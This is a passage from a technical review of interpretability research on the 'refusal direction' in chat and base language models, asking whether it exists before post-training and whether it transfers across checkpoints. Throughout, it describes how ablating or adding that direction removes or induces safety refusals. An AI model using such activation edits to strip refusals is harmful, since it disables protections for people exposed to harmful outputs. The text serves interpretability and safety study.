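The table shows an invented case in which $h$ and $r$ are perpendicular, equally long and identical in the base and chat models. In the last row, the chat model refuses a harmful request whose activation is $h + r$.

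| | Fitted in the chat model | Fitted in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful prompts refused | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Share of harmless prompts refused | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Fitted direction | $h + 0.93r$ | $h + 0.20r$ |
| Cosine with $r$ | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Share of the request's refusal component removed by ablation | 96% | 23% |

The two fitted directions have a cosine similarity of 0.85, but one removes nearly all of the refusal component and the other removes less than a quarter of it. The base model's direction would seem outdated even though post-training had changed only how often the model refuses and left both vectors the same.

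Adding the base model's direction might still cause refusal, because the chat model could respond to the added harmfulness signal. That may help explain why adding the direction to the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B caused refusals, while removing it didn't prevent them. The explanation is incomplete, because if the model refuses when it detects harm, removing the harmfulness signal should prevent refusals too, unless the model can also detect harm in another way.

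Real activations don't follow the formula exactly. If they did, comparing refused with answered prompts would give $r$ both among harmful prompts and among benign ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes both comparisons in Gemma 2 9B and finds a cosine of only about 0.28 between the two directions. Refitting each direction on new samples gave cosines of 0.86 and 0.77, so noise accounts for only part of the gap. Differences between the prompts may explain some of the rest, since the harmful requests a model refuses may be more blatant than those it answers. But the result fits the other evidence that refusals don't all share one representation.

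In the chat models tested so far, one direction is usually enough to control refusals that come from safety training. This is a narrower version of the first of the three senses of "single", and the other two do not hold.

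## What base models already represent about refusal

Post-training could create a refusal direction from nothing, or it could repurpose an existing one. Researchers have tried to tell which by looking for the chat model's direction in the base model, testing whether base models refuse at all, and checking whether the direction can be built from features the base model already has.

### The chat model's direction in base models

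In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues checked whether the refusal directions of four chat models also appear in the corresponding base models. They ran each pair of models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, each followed by a newline, and computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at that newline. In all four base models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

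This result is only correlational, because Arditi and colleagues neither added nor removed the direction in the base models. It doesn't show that a base model uses the direction for anything. A model trained on a lot of text about weapons and fraud probably represents requests about them differently from requests for recipes, whether or not it ever refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that representations of harmfulness and refusal are partly distinct in chat models, so the high cosines in base models could reflect harmfulness, topic or wording alone.

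Arditi and colleagues also assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests, since a base model given a question may continue with another question. If that were always true, the direction would have no refusals to control in the base model.

### Base models refuse some harmful requests

Base models refuse many harmful requests when the prompt looks like a conversation. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, along with their chat versions, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. LLaMA 1 7B's chat version is called Vicuna. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not declining at random. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase, so they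 probably missed some of the base models' less conventional refusals.

Arditi and colleagues gave base models only the instruction, while Kissane and colleagues labelled it as a user's turn and left the assistant's turn for the model to complete. Qwen's base model handled its chat model's format well. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers changed the labels slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have given the base model too many hints. They warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's answers, so the 48% depends partly on the prompts used. They also credit Qi and colleagues with earlier evidence of refusals in two other base models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 1 7B.

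### Using the chat model's direction on the base model

Kissane and colleagues also ran the causal test missing from the earlier appendix. They used backward transfer, which means applying a direction from a later checkpoint (here the chat model) to an earlier one (the base model). For each model, they computed a direction as the difference in means from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then applied both the base model's own direction and the chat model's direction to the base model.

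Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusal of harmful requests to over 88% and also made them refuse harmless requests. The answers differed slightly depending on which of the two directions the researchers added. They tuned the strength of the added vector, so the result doesn't show what the direction would do at its original length. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests. The researchers conclude that these two base models already use the same refusal mechanism as their chat versions, and that chat training strengthens it.

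The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. Kissane and colleagues compared the interventions with the unmodified model but report no control using random directions. That control matters more for this Qwen model, which has only half a billion parameters, because removing random directions can noticeably weaken refusal even in a model with 1.7 billion.

Even where backward transfer succeeds, the base model's direction may not work in the chat model. In the earlier simplified case, the fitted direction was $h + (p-q)\,r$, with $h$ for harmfulness, $r$ for an upcoming refusal and $p-q$ for the gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. If $h$ and $r$ are again perpendicular and equally long, the average refusal rates above give:

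| | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful minus harmless prompts | 0.90 − 0.03 | 0.48 − 0.03 |
| Fitted direction | $h + 0.87r$ | $h + 0.45r$ |
| Refusal component that ablation removes from $h + r$ | 93% | 54% |

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, yet the chat model's direction removes far more of the refusal component. The chat model's direction could therefore work well in the base model even if the base model's direction worked poorly in the chat model. Du and colleagues later tested forward transfer, which means using the base model's direction in the chat model.

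### The exception of LLaMA 1

Meta gathered LLaMA 1's web data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so that data can't include refusals copied from ChatGPT. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralising ones.

Adding a refusal direction caused refusals in LLaMA 1 too, but the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an incompetent refusal, in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. Ablating a refusal direction did not prevent refusals in the base model. In Vicuna, ablation prevented refusals with only one of the two directions, the chat model's.

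The base model's direction has much less effect in Vicuna than Vicuna's own direction does. Ablating it had already failed in the base model, so this isn't a case of a direction that once controlled refusal and then stopped. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat training changed the refusal mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the other two models. They also mention that the base model may not rely on a single direction, or that finding the right one may take different prompts or a different method. If the extracted direction captured the base model's refusal poorly, that would explain both failures without any change in the mechanism.

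The missing ChatGPT text is only one possible reason why LLaMA 1 behaved differently. LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable than Gemma 2 9B, and it sometimes just repeated the instruction.

### Why base models refuse

Refusals written by ChatGPT may have leaked into the training data of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which were trained after ChatGPT's release, but this can't explain refusal in LLaMA 1.

A comment under the post describes a further test on Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public text collection that predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and the assistant, and 100% when it used Vicuna's system prompt, although many of those refusals were incompetent. Vicuna's system prompt describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and doesn't mention refusing. The comment gives no refusal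 rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been refusing nearly everything.

A second explanation is that developers no longer train base models on raw web text alone. Kissane and colleagues added this to their limitations after Lawrence Chan raised it in a comment. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5's data may have been similar, but its developers have not disclosed enough to confirm this.

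Researchers can add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers trained their own base models and added reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Attacks on the ordinary base model succeeded 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained with reflections. A failed attack isn't necessarily a refusal, but the difference appeared before any fine-tuning. These experiments show that pretraining data can make a base model safer, but they don't show that it caused the refusals in Qwen or Gemma.

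The third explanation is that refusal comes from ordinary prediction. A base model continues a document plausibly, and an assistant given a harmful instruction would plausibly decline it. One commenter adds that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Another suggestion is that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how, which would fit the incompetent refusals in LLaMA 1 and Pythia. Prediction could also explain why the system prompt affected Pythia so much, since the prompt makes it clearer that the next speaker is an assistant.

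These explanations are compatible. Results from the two older models suggest that ordinary text is enough for a base model to produce some refusals. Chatbot text or curated data could explain the more polished refusals of newer base models, and perhaps why a single direction controls them. A good test would be to train matching base models with and without chatbot text and fit a refusal direction in each.

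### Rebuilding the direction from the base model's features

Sparse autoencoders allow a different test: whether parts that the base model already has can be combined into the chat model's refusal direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of features. In a common version, it turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

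$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constant vectors $b$ to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions. An SAE may have 65,536 features with only 100 active at a time. This limit pushes each feature towards a fairly specific meaning, such as Python code.

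Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reconstruct the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B's chat model from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. SAEs trained on the base model's activations produced a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, so base-model features capture most of the direction. Training these SAEs further on chat conversations raised the similarity to 0.98.

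These features also affect what chat models do. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers selected 20 features for each harmful prompt and reversed their activity, which made the chat models comply more often. Some of these features concerned harm and others were closer to refusal. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features much more than suppressing random features did. This is better evidence than high cosine similarity alone that the base model's features represent more than harm in general, although the researchers measured their effects only in the chat models.

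The second set of SAEs had also learned from different text, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.98 may not mean that chat training created something new. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) separated the two factors by training four SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and text (the Pile or a collection of chat conversations). An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

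A likely reason is that harmful instructions are rare in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on the Pile gains little from a separate feature for them. In an SAE trained on the chat model's activations with Pile text, the feature closest to the refusal direction responded to mentions of harm anywhere in a request. With chat text, the closest feature responded mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. These results come from one small model and one SAE for each combination, and Qwen 1.5 may have seen instruction data in pretraining.

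### Existing features that respond to new things

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that post-training mostly changes when existing features become active. They trained SAEs on six base models using web text, then applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance the SAEs failed to explain was only 7–8% higher on chat conversations than in the original setting. But when the base and chat models' activations for the same token differed substantially, the two models usually shared fewer than half of their active features.

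They then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each of the SAE's 65,536 features, they measured how much more active it was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. For each model, they took the 64 features with the largest differences and searched for the weighted sum, with no negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction. They tested both reconstructions on the chat model.

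| | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the chat model's refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusal of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Only 5 of the 64 features were on both lists. The best weighted sum of 64 random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.17 with the target, even with negative weights allowed. Both reconstructions had higher cosines, but only the one built from features chosen in the chat model controlled refusal well. Ablating it was about as effective as ablating the original direction, despite a cosine of only 0.51.

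Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposes features that the base model already has. The low overlap between the lists may exaggerate the change, because they gave the chat model its usual conversation format but gave the base model only the instruction followed by a newline. They describe refusal as absent from base models, yet the base version of the larger Gemma 2 9B refused many harmful requests once the prompt contained a labelled turn for the assistant. Some features that seem to have changed their role might therefore also become active in the base model if it received the same format.

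Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked instead for features that exist only in the chat model. They used a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once. It gives each feature one strength $f_j(x)$ for a given text $x$, but two directions, one per model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

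If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ is not, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model. The researchers found that an earlier training method often produced this pattern for features present in both models. Its penalty on long vectors could shrink a weak base direction to zero, or the crosscoder could represent the same concept in the base model through other features. A different training method largely avoided both problems.

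With the improved method, the crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B still contained several refusal features specific to the chat model. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to unethical content based on stereotypes. Forty percent of all the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that structure a conversation, which ordinary web text seldom contains.

Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, so this may only appear to contradict the idea that chat training reuses old features rather than creating new ones. They can't tell the two apart because the crosscoder gives each feature a single strength, $f_j(x)$, shared by both models. If both models have the same feature direction but only the chat model uses it on harmful requests, the crosscoder can't make the feature strong in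 one model and zero in the other, so it may add a separate feature with no base direction. The same change could then count as a new feature in a crosscoder and as drift in an SAE trained on the base model.

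## Testing a base model's direction on the post-trained model

The claim that a base model's refusal direction stops working after post-training rests mainly on experiments by Du and colleagues. They fitted directions in base models from three families and used them to intervene in the corresponding chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction had almost no effect. Results for the other two families were more mixed. The base and chat fits also differed in ways that could have caused the failures.

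### The result in Llama-3.1-8B

Du and colleagues largely followed Arditi and colleagues' method. They took all the harmful instructions from AdvBench and chose the layer and token position separately for each model. Each test used 100 prompts, and an answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase.

The three tested models are Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's base model on its own data. The SFT model is therefore a separate descendant of the base model, not an intermediate stage in training Instruct.

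| Model tested | Source of the direction | Refusal of harmful prompts, direction ablated | Refusal of harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Base | Base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SFT | no intervention | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFT | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SFT | Base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | no intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 0.01 | 1.00 |
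| Instruct | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.95 | 0.08 |

In the Instruct model, the native direction controls refusal almost completely, and the base model's direction barely affects it. With 100 prompts, sampling noise alone could produce the difference between 0.98 and 0.95. The base model's direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the other two directions.

However, ablating this direction barely lowered refusal in the base model either, from 0.21 to 0.17. So when ablating it failed to remove refusals from Instruct, the direction had not lost an earlier effect. The same was true of LLaMA 1's direction in Vicuna.

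Addition is better evidence of a loss, because adding the vector made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts and Instruct only 8%. Some of the 59% may not be safety refusals, since the list of stock phrases includes "I don't" and "I am not", which can also open an ordinary sentence or an admission of ignorance.

Surprisingly, ablating the SFT model's direction lowered refusal by 20 points in the SFT model but by 62 points in Instruct. The effect of ablation thus depends on the model as well as the vector, so a weak result in one model doesn't show that the vector is poor.

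Two organisations trained the SFT model and Instruct separately, yet the SFT model's direction works to some extent in Instruct. If each organisation's training had created refusal along an arbitrary new direction, the SFT model's direction should have done no better in Instruct than a random one. Similar training data could have led to similar directions, or both training runs could have built on something in the base model that the difference in means did not capture there.

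Du and colleagues treat the score of 0.85 in the SFT model as an anomaly. They suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse, and that preference optimisation (DPO) later reduced this tendency in Instruct. But the two models also come from different developers and were trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

The SFT model may also refuse more readily in response to the harmfulness signal in the base model's direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests that this signal alone is sometimes not enough to cause refusal.

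A refusal rate near zero also does not show how close a model is to refusing. Marshall and colleagues point out that adding a vector does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. The SFT and Instruct models both answer nearly all harmless prompts, but the same vector will cause more refusals in the SFT model if that model is closer to its refusal threshold.

### Qwen and Gemma

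Du and colleagues repeated the test on the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The last column below shows the change caused by the base model's direction divided by the change caused by the native one.

| Chat model | Test | No intervention | Native direction | Base direction | Share of native effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3% |
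| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 89% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 10% |

They conclude that neither base model's direction can control its chat model. The Gemma results support this, but the conclusion is too strong for Qwen, where ablating the base model's direction prevented most refusals and had 89% of the native direction's effect. That direction is not stale for removal by the definition of "stale" used here.

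If the base model's vector were shorter than the native one, that would explain why addition worked less well in Qwen. A vector's length doesn't affect ablation, but Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length. Suppose the base model's vector had a cosine of 0.95 with the native one but was half as long. Ablating it would remove about 90% of a signal lying along the native direction ($0.95^2$), but adding it would move activations only 48% as far in that direction as adding the native vector ($0.5 \times 0.95$).

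Du and colleagues report no control with random directions for the Qwen tests, which is a weakness for a model this small. The fall from 0.85 to 0.13 is much larger than the effect of random directions in the 1.7-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, but that model is more than three times as large.

The best evidence that a base model's refusal direction can stop working after post-training comes from Gemma. Kissane and colleagues first found that ablating a refusal direction nearly eliminated refusals in Gemma's base model. Du and colleagues later ablated the base model's direction in the chat model, which still had an 87% refusal rate. However, the two groups fitted their directions separately, so a direct test would require ablating the same vector in both models.

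### Other directions that transfer

If a general change in the model's coordinates had caused the failures, directions for other concepts should fail too. Du and colleagues tested this with a truthfulness direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements. They added or subtracted it to change whether the model labeled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" true or false.

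Their measure uses $P$, the average probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of answering "FALSE". If $P^-$ is this difference for false statements before the intervention and $\tilde P^-$ is the difference afterwards, the effect is

$$\frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1 - P^-}.$$

A value of 1 means the model confidently calls every false statement true, and 0 means no change. A matching formula covers true statements. Across six datasets, the native direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on any one dataset. Results were similar for the SFT model and Mistral 7B.

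Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that a different kind of vector partly transfers between related models. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning when added at every layer. They scored transfer on a scale where 1 means the transferred vectors improve the receiving model as much as its own vectors do.

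| Model family | From base to Instruct | From Instruct to base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Forward transfer worked better than backward transfer here, the opposite of the pattern reported for refusal. The base model's refusal direction failed in this same Llama pair, so post-training can't have changed the model so much that no vector from the base model works on it.

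The truthfulness and refusal tests used different conditions, so comparing their results is not a controlled comparison. The truthfulness tests used the same prompts, layers and token position in every Llama model. They also measured a choice between two words, which the base model could already make, and the base model's own truthfulness direction scored 0.61 to 0.83 on this measure. For refusal, the Llama base and chat models received different prompt formats and used different token positions, and the base model rarely refused. Truthfulness might have transferred less well under those conditions. Du and colleagues also tested truthfulness only by adding and subtracting the vector, so these results don't show how ablation would transfer.

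### How an unmoved axis can look stale

A base model's direction can fail every transfer test even when the part of the model that controls refusal has not changed. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and both the base model and the post-trained model refuse when the first number exceeds 1.5. In both models, the second number reflects the topic of the request and has no effect on refusal.

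Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models. In the base model, harmful requests average (0.2, 2), because the model recognises the topic but has little tendency to refuse. Post-training strengthens that tendency, so harmful requests now average (3, 2). The fitted directions are therefore (0.2, 2) in the base model and (3, 2) in the post-trained one. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 3 + 2 \times 2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 2^2}\,\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}} = 0.63.$$

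The base model's direction has a cosine of only 0.10 with the axis that drives refusal, compared with 0.83 for the post-trained model's direction, so the two directions give very different results in the behavioural tests. The last row uses an unusual harmful request at (1.8, 2), which the base model does refuse.

| Test | With the base direction | With the post-trained direction |
|---|---|---|
| Add to a harmless request in either model | (0.2, 2): answers | (3, 2): refuses |
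| Ablate from a harmful request in the post-trained model | (2.77, −0.28): still refuses | (0, 0): answers |
| Ablate from the refused request in the base model | (1.58, −0.16): still refuses | (−0.37, 0.55): answers |

Kissane and colleagues' results combined with Du and colleagues' show that, in Gemma, the base model's direction fails in the post-trained model even though the post-trained model's direction works in the base model. This asymmetry can occur without post-training moving the refusal direction. In the example, the axis that drives refusal and the threshold stay the same, and post-training only makes harmful requests score higher on that axis.

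Lengthening the base model's vector to match the native one gives (0.36, 3.59), which is still far short of the threshold. The vector would have to be at least 7.5 times its original length to cause a refusal, and at that length it would shift the second number by 15. In a real model, a shift that large could make the text incoherent.

The example doesn't reproduce all of the Llama results. Adding the base model's direction made the real base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts, so the vector must have had a substantial component that drives refusal there. Some other change is needed to explain why the same vector fails in Instruct, such as a higher threshold for refusal, which would be plausible for a model trained to answer harmless requests. Post-training could also have moved the axis that drives refusal. Cosines and transfer scores for a single fitted vector can't distinguish between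 these explanations.

### How the base and chat fits differed

Apart from post-training, the three families differed in how closely the base model's fit matched the chat model's.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer in both models | 11 | 13 | 23 |
| Token position, base model | fourth from the end | last | last |
| Token position, chat model | last | last | last |
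| Prompt format, base model | plain speaker labels | same as the chat model's | close to the chat model's |
| Share of native effect under ablation | 3% | 89% | 11% |

The layers match in every family, so they can't explain the failures. The token positions might explain some of the failure in Llama. The base model's template adds only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon after the instruction, so the fourth token from the end is probably the last token of the instruction.

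In the chat models discussed earlier, harmfulness was clearest at the end of the instruction and refusal was clearest at the last marker, so the base and Instruct directions in Llama may represent different concepts. But both Gemma directions came from the last position, so a difference in position can't explain the failure in Gemma.

The prompt format can affect the difference in means even though harmful and harmless prompts share the template. Anything the template adds equally to every activation cancels out, but the format also affects how much the model behaves like an assistant, as Pythia's response to Vicuna's system prompt showed. A base model may represent an upcoming refusal much more strongly in one format than in another, and that difference doesn't cancel out.

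The low refusal rate of Llama's base model is probably a bigger problem. In the simplified model used earlier, the fitted direction is harmfulness $h$ plus a refusal component $r$ multiplied by the gap between the two refusal rates. Llama's rates give $h + 0.20r$ for the base model and $h + 0.98r$ for Instruct. Under the same assumptions as before, ablating the base model's direction removes 23% of a refused request's refusal component, while ablating Instruct's direction removes 99%. This difference appears even if $h$ and $r$ are the same in both models.

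Few refusals also provide less evidence for selecting a direction. This problem is probably smaller for the other two families, because Kissane and colleagues found that those base models refused often enough for the effect of ablation to be clear.

Vector length may explain why addition failed. A base model that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts less strongly will produce a shorter difference in means. Giving the vectors the same length wouldn't fully correct for this, because the typical size of activations can also differ between models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, divide the difference in means at each layer by the average length of the activations there, which makes the strength of refusal signals easier to compare. Neither vector length nor activation size can explain why ablation failed in Llama and Gemma.

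Gemma's result is the hardest to attribute to how the researchers fitted the direction, because the layer and position were the same in both models, the formats were similar, and vector length doesn't affect ablation. The difference in means could still be confounded, as in the example where the axis didn't move.

### Earlier evidence from Llama 2

In an earlier study, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and the desire to survive, transfer from a base model to its chat model. They fitted the vectors in the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The vectors had a substantial effect in the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Vectors fitted in the chat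 model itself worked best in the same range, around layer 13.

The fitting method may explain much of the difference from Du and colleagues' results. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They ran each question twice, once with each answer's letter at the end, and averaged the difference in activations at that letter. Both runs contain the same question, so its topic largely cancels out. In the simplified model, this removes most of $h$. The base model also doesn't have to refuse anything, because the researchers supply the answers.

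The test mainly measured how likely the model was to choose the letter of the refusing answer, which is narrower than refusal in ordinary conversation. In Llama 2 13B's chat model, this probability was 0.78 normally, 0.86 after adding the model's own refusal vector and 0.56 after subtracting it. When the 7B chat model wrote free answers instead, adding or subtracting the vector at the same strength hardly changed how much they refused, which GPT-4 rated at about 4.6 out of 10 in every case. The base model's vector may therefore have affected the choice of a letter without affecting whether the chat model refuses a real request.

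Panickssery and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between base and chat vectors fell in later layers, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. An early forum write-up, *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, reports that the similarity recovered to about 0.9 near layer 11 for some behaviours. It covers traits such as sycophancy and agreeableness, not refusal. If the same pattern holds for refusal, a test at one layer could miss a direction that transfers well at another.

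### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of the comparison in other models, but neither steers a post-trained model with the base model's direction. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods each, on data that included both harmless instructions and harmful requests. In all three families, every method moved the difference-in-means direction away from the base model's.

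The researchers trained the models themselves, so these changes can't come from a chat developer's unknown data or from later stages of training. But the cosine is also lower when the axis hasn't moved, so the finding doesn't establish that the base models' directions had stopped working.

Qwen3-8B may be a better candidate for a transfer test than Llama or Gemma. Its base model gave unsafe answers to 33% of requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 66% for Llama and 72% for Gemma. The Qwen base model may therefore refuse often enough for researchers to fit and test a direction properly, although a safe answer isn't always a refusal.

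By contrast, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, reports that the OLMo 2 1B base model rarely refused any of 60 harmful prompts, and that ablating its own refusal direction made almost no difference. If such a direction failed to transfer to the chat model, we would learn little about what post-training had changed.

Cosine similarity to the native direction is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a vector to transfer, at least for the behaviour studied in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). The paper tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge cues in their prompts. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector fitted on one dataset worked on others even though it wasn't aligned with the vectors fitted on them. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect.

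### What a fair test needs

Researchers first need a direction that works in the base model under both addition and ablation. Otherwise, a failed transfer could just mean that the original fit was poor. To find such a direction, they could look for a prompt format in which the base model refuses harmful requests fairly often, or fit the direction from supplied answers, as Panickssery and colleagues did.

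For the test to be informative, the native direction also has to work in the chat model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* makes this point about Gemma-3 4B, where steering had almost no effect on one dataset, so there was little effect to transfer. The same problem limits the ablation test in the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the native direction prevented only a fifth of refusals, so a good transferred direction would be hard to distinguish from a useless one.

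Several other controls would address the differences between the fits:

- **Matched measurements.** Researchers should fit both directions with the same prompts, format, layer and token position, then repeat the test at several layers and positions. A result that holds at only one of them could come from where the researchers measured.
- **A range of strengths.** Bhalla and colleagues plot refusal against steering strength for an earlier checkpoint's vector and for the native one. They point out that a flat curve for the old vector could mean either that the model relies on a rotated direction or that no single direction steers it any longer. The native curve helps to distinguish the two, because it should also be flat in the second case.
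- **Random and unrelated directions.** *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) compares transferred, native and random directions at each strength. A stricter control for a base model would be a direction fitted there in the same way for an unrelated distinction, such as the topic of a harmless request.
- **A realistic ceiling.** Fitting the native direction again on new prompts would show how much of its effect survives a change of sample. The base model's direction can't reasonably be expected to do better than that second native fit.
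- **Checks on the answers.** A judge model should score whether answers are coherent and whether they comply.
- **Repeated runs.** Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. A difference of a few points, such as 0.98 against 0.95, therefore needs more prompts or several runs.

Transfers between different architectures need a further control. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* fits a map from one model's activations to another's and sends the refusal direction through it. As a control, the researchers send a random vector through the same map, then make it perpendicular to the receiving model's refusal direction. This rules out the possibility that any mapped vector would work. A base model and its chat model already share coordinates, so a researcher can first test the direction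 without a map. If the direction fails unmapped but works after passing through a map fitted on ordinary text, that would suggest that post-training rotated the model's representations more generally.

The test should also use several fitting methods, because the difference in means can miss a direction that controls refusal and that whitening or gradient fitting would find. If a second direction from the same base model passes both tests in that model and also controls refusal in the chat model, the first direction failed because of how it was fitted. If directions from several methods work in the base model but all fail in the chat model, while a direction fitted on the chat model itself succeeds, there is much stronger evidence that the refusal mechanism changed.

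## How the direction changes across the stages of post-training

Checkpoints from the stages between a base model and its finished chat model help show when and why a direction changed, which comparing only those two models doesn't. In two OLMo models, the fitted direction changes a lot between the base model and SFT, then stays much the same through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish that SFT moved an existing refusal direction, because several kinds of change inside a model can make an old vector ineffective.

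### Three ways to lose an effect

A simplified formula helps to separate these changes. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal depend on the activations only through a direction $w$, the one that later layers respond to. Adding a unit vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ then gives

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \alpha\,(w \cdot v),$$

where $P$ is the probability of refusal and $\eta$ is the log-odds without steering. Plotting $P$ against $\alpha$ gives an S-shaped dose-response curve. The product $w \cdot v$ sets its steepness, and $\eta$ determines how much steering it takes to reach a refusal rate of 50%.

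An old vector could lose its effect for any of these reasons:

- The feature has rotated. Harmful requests now shift the activations in a new direction, and later layers respond to that direction.
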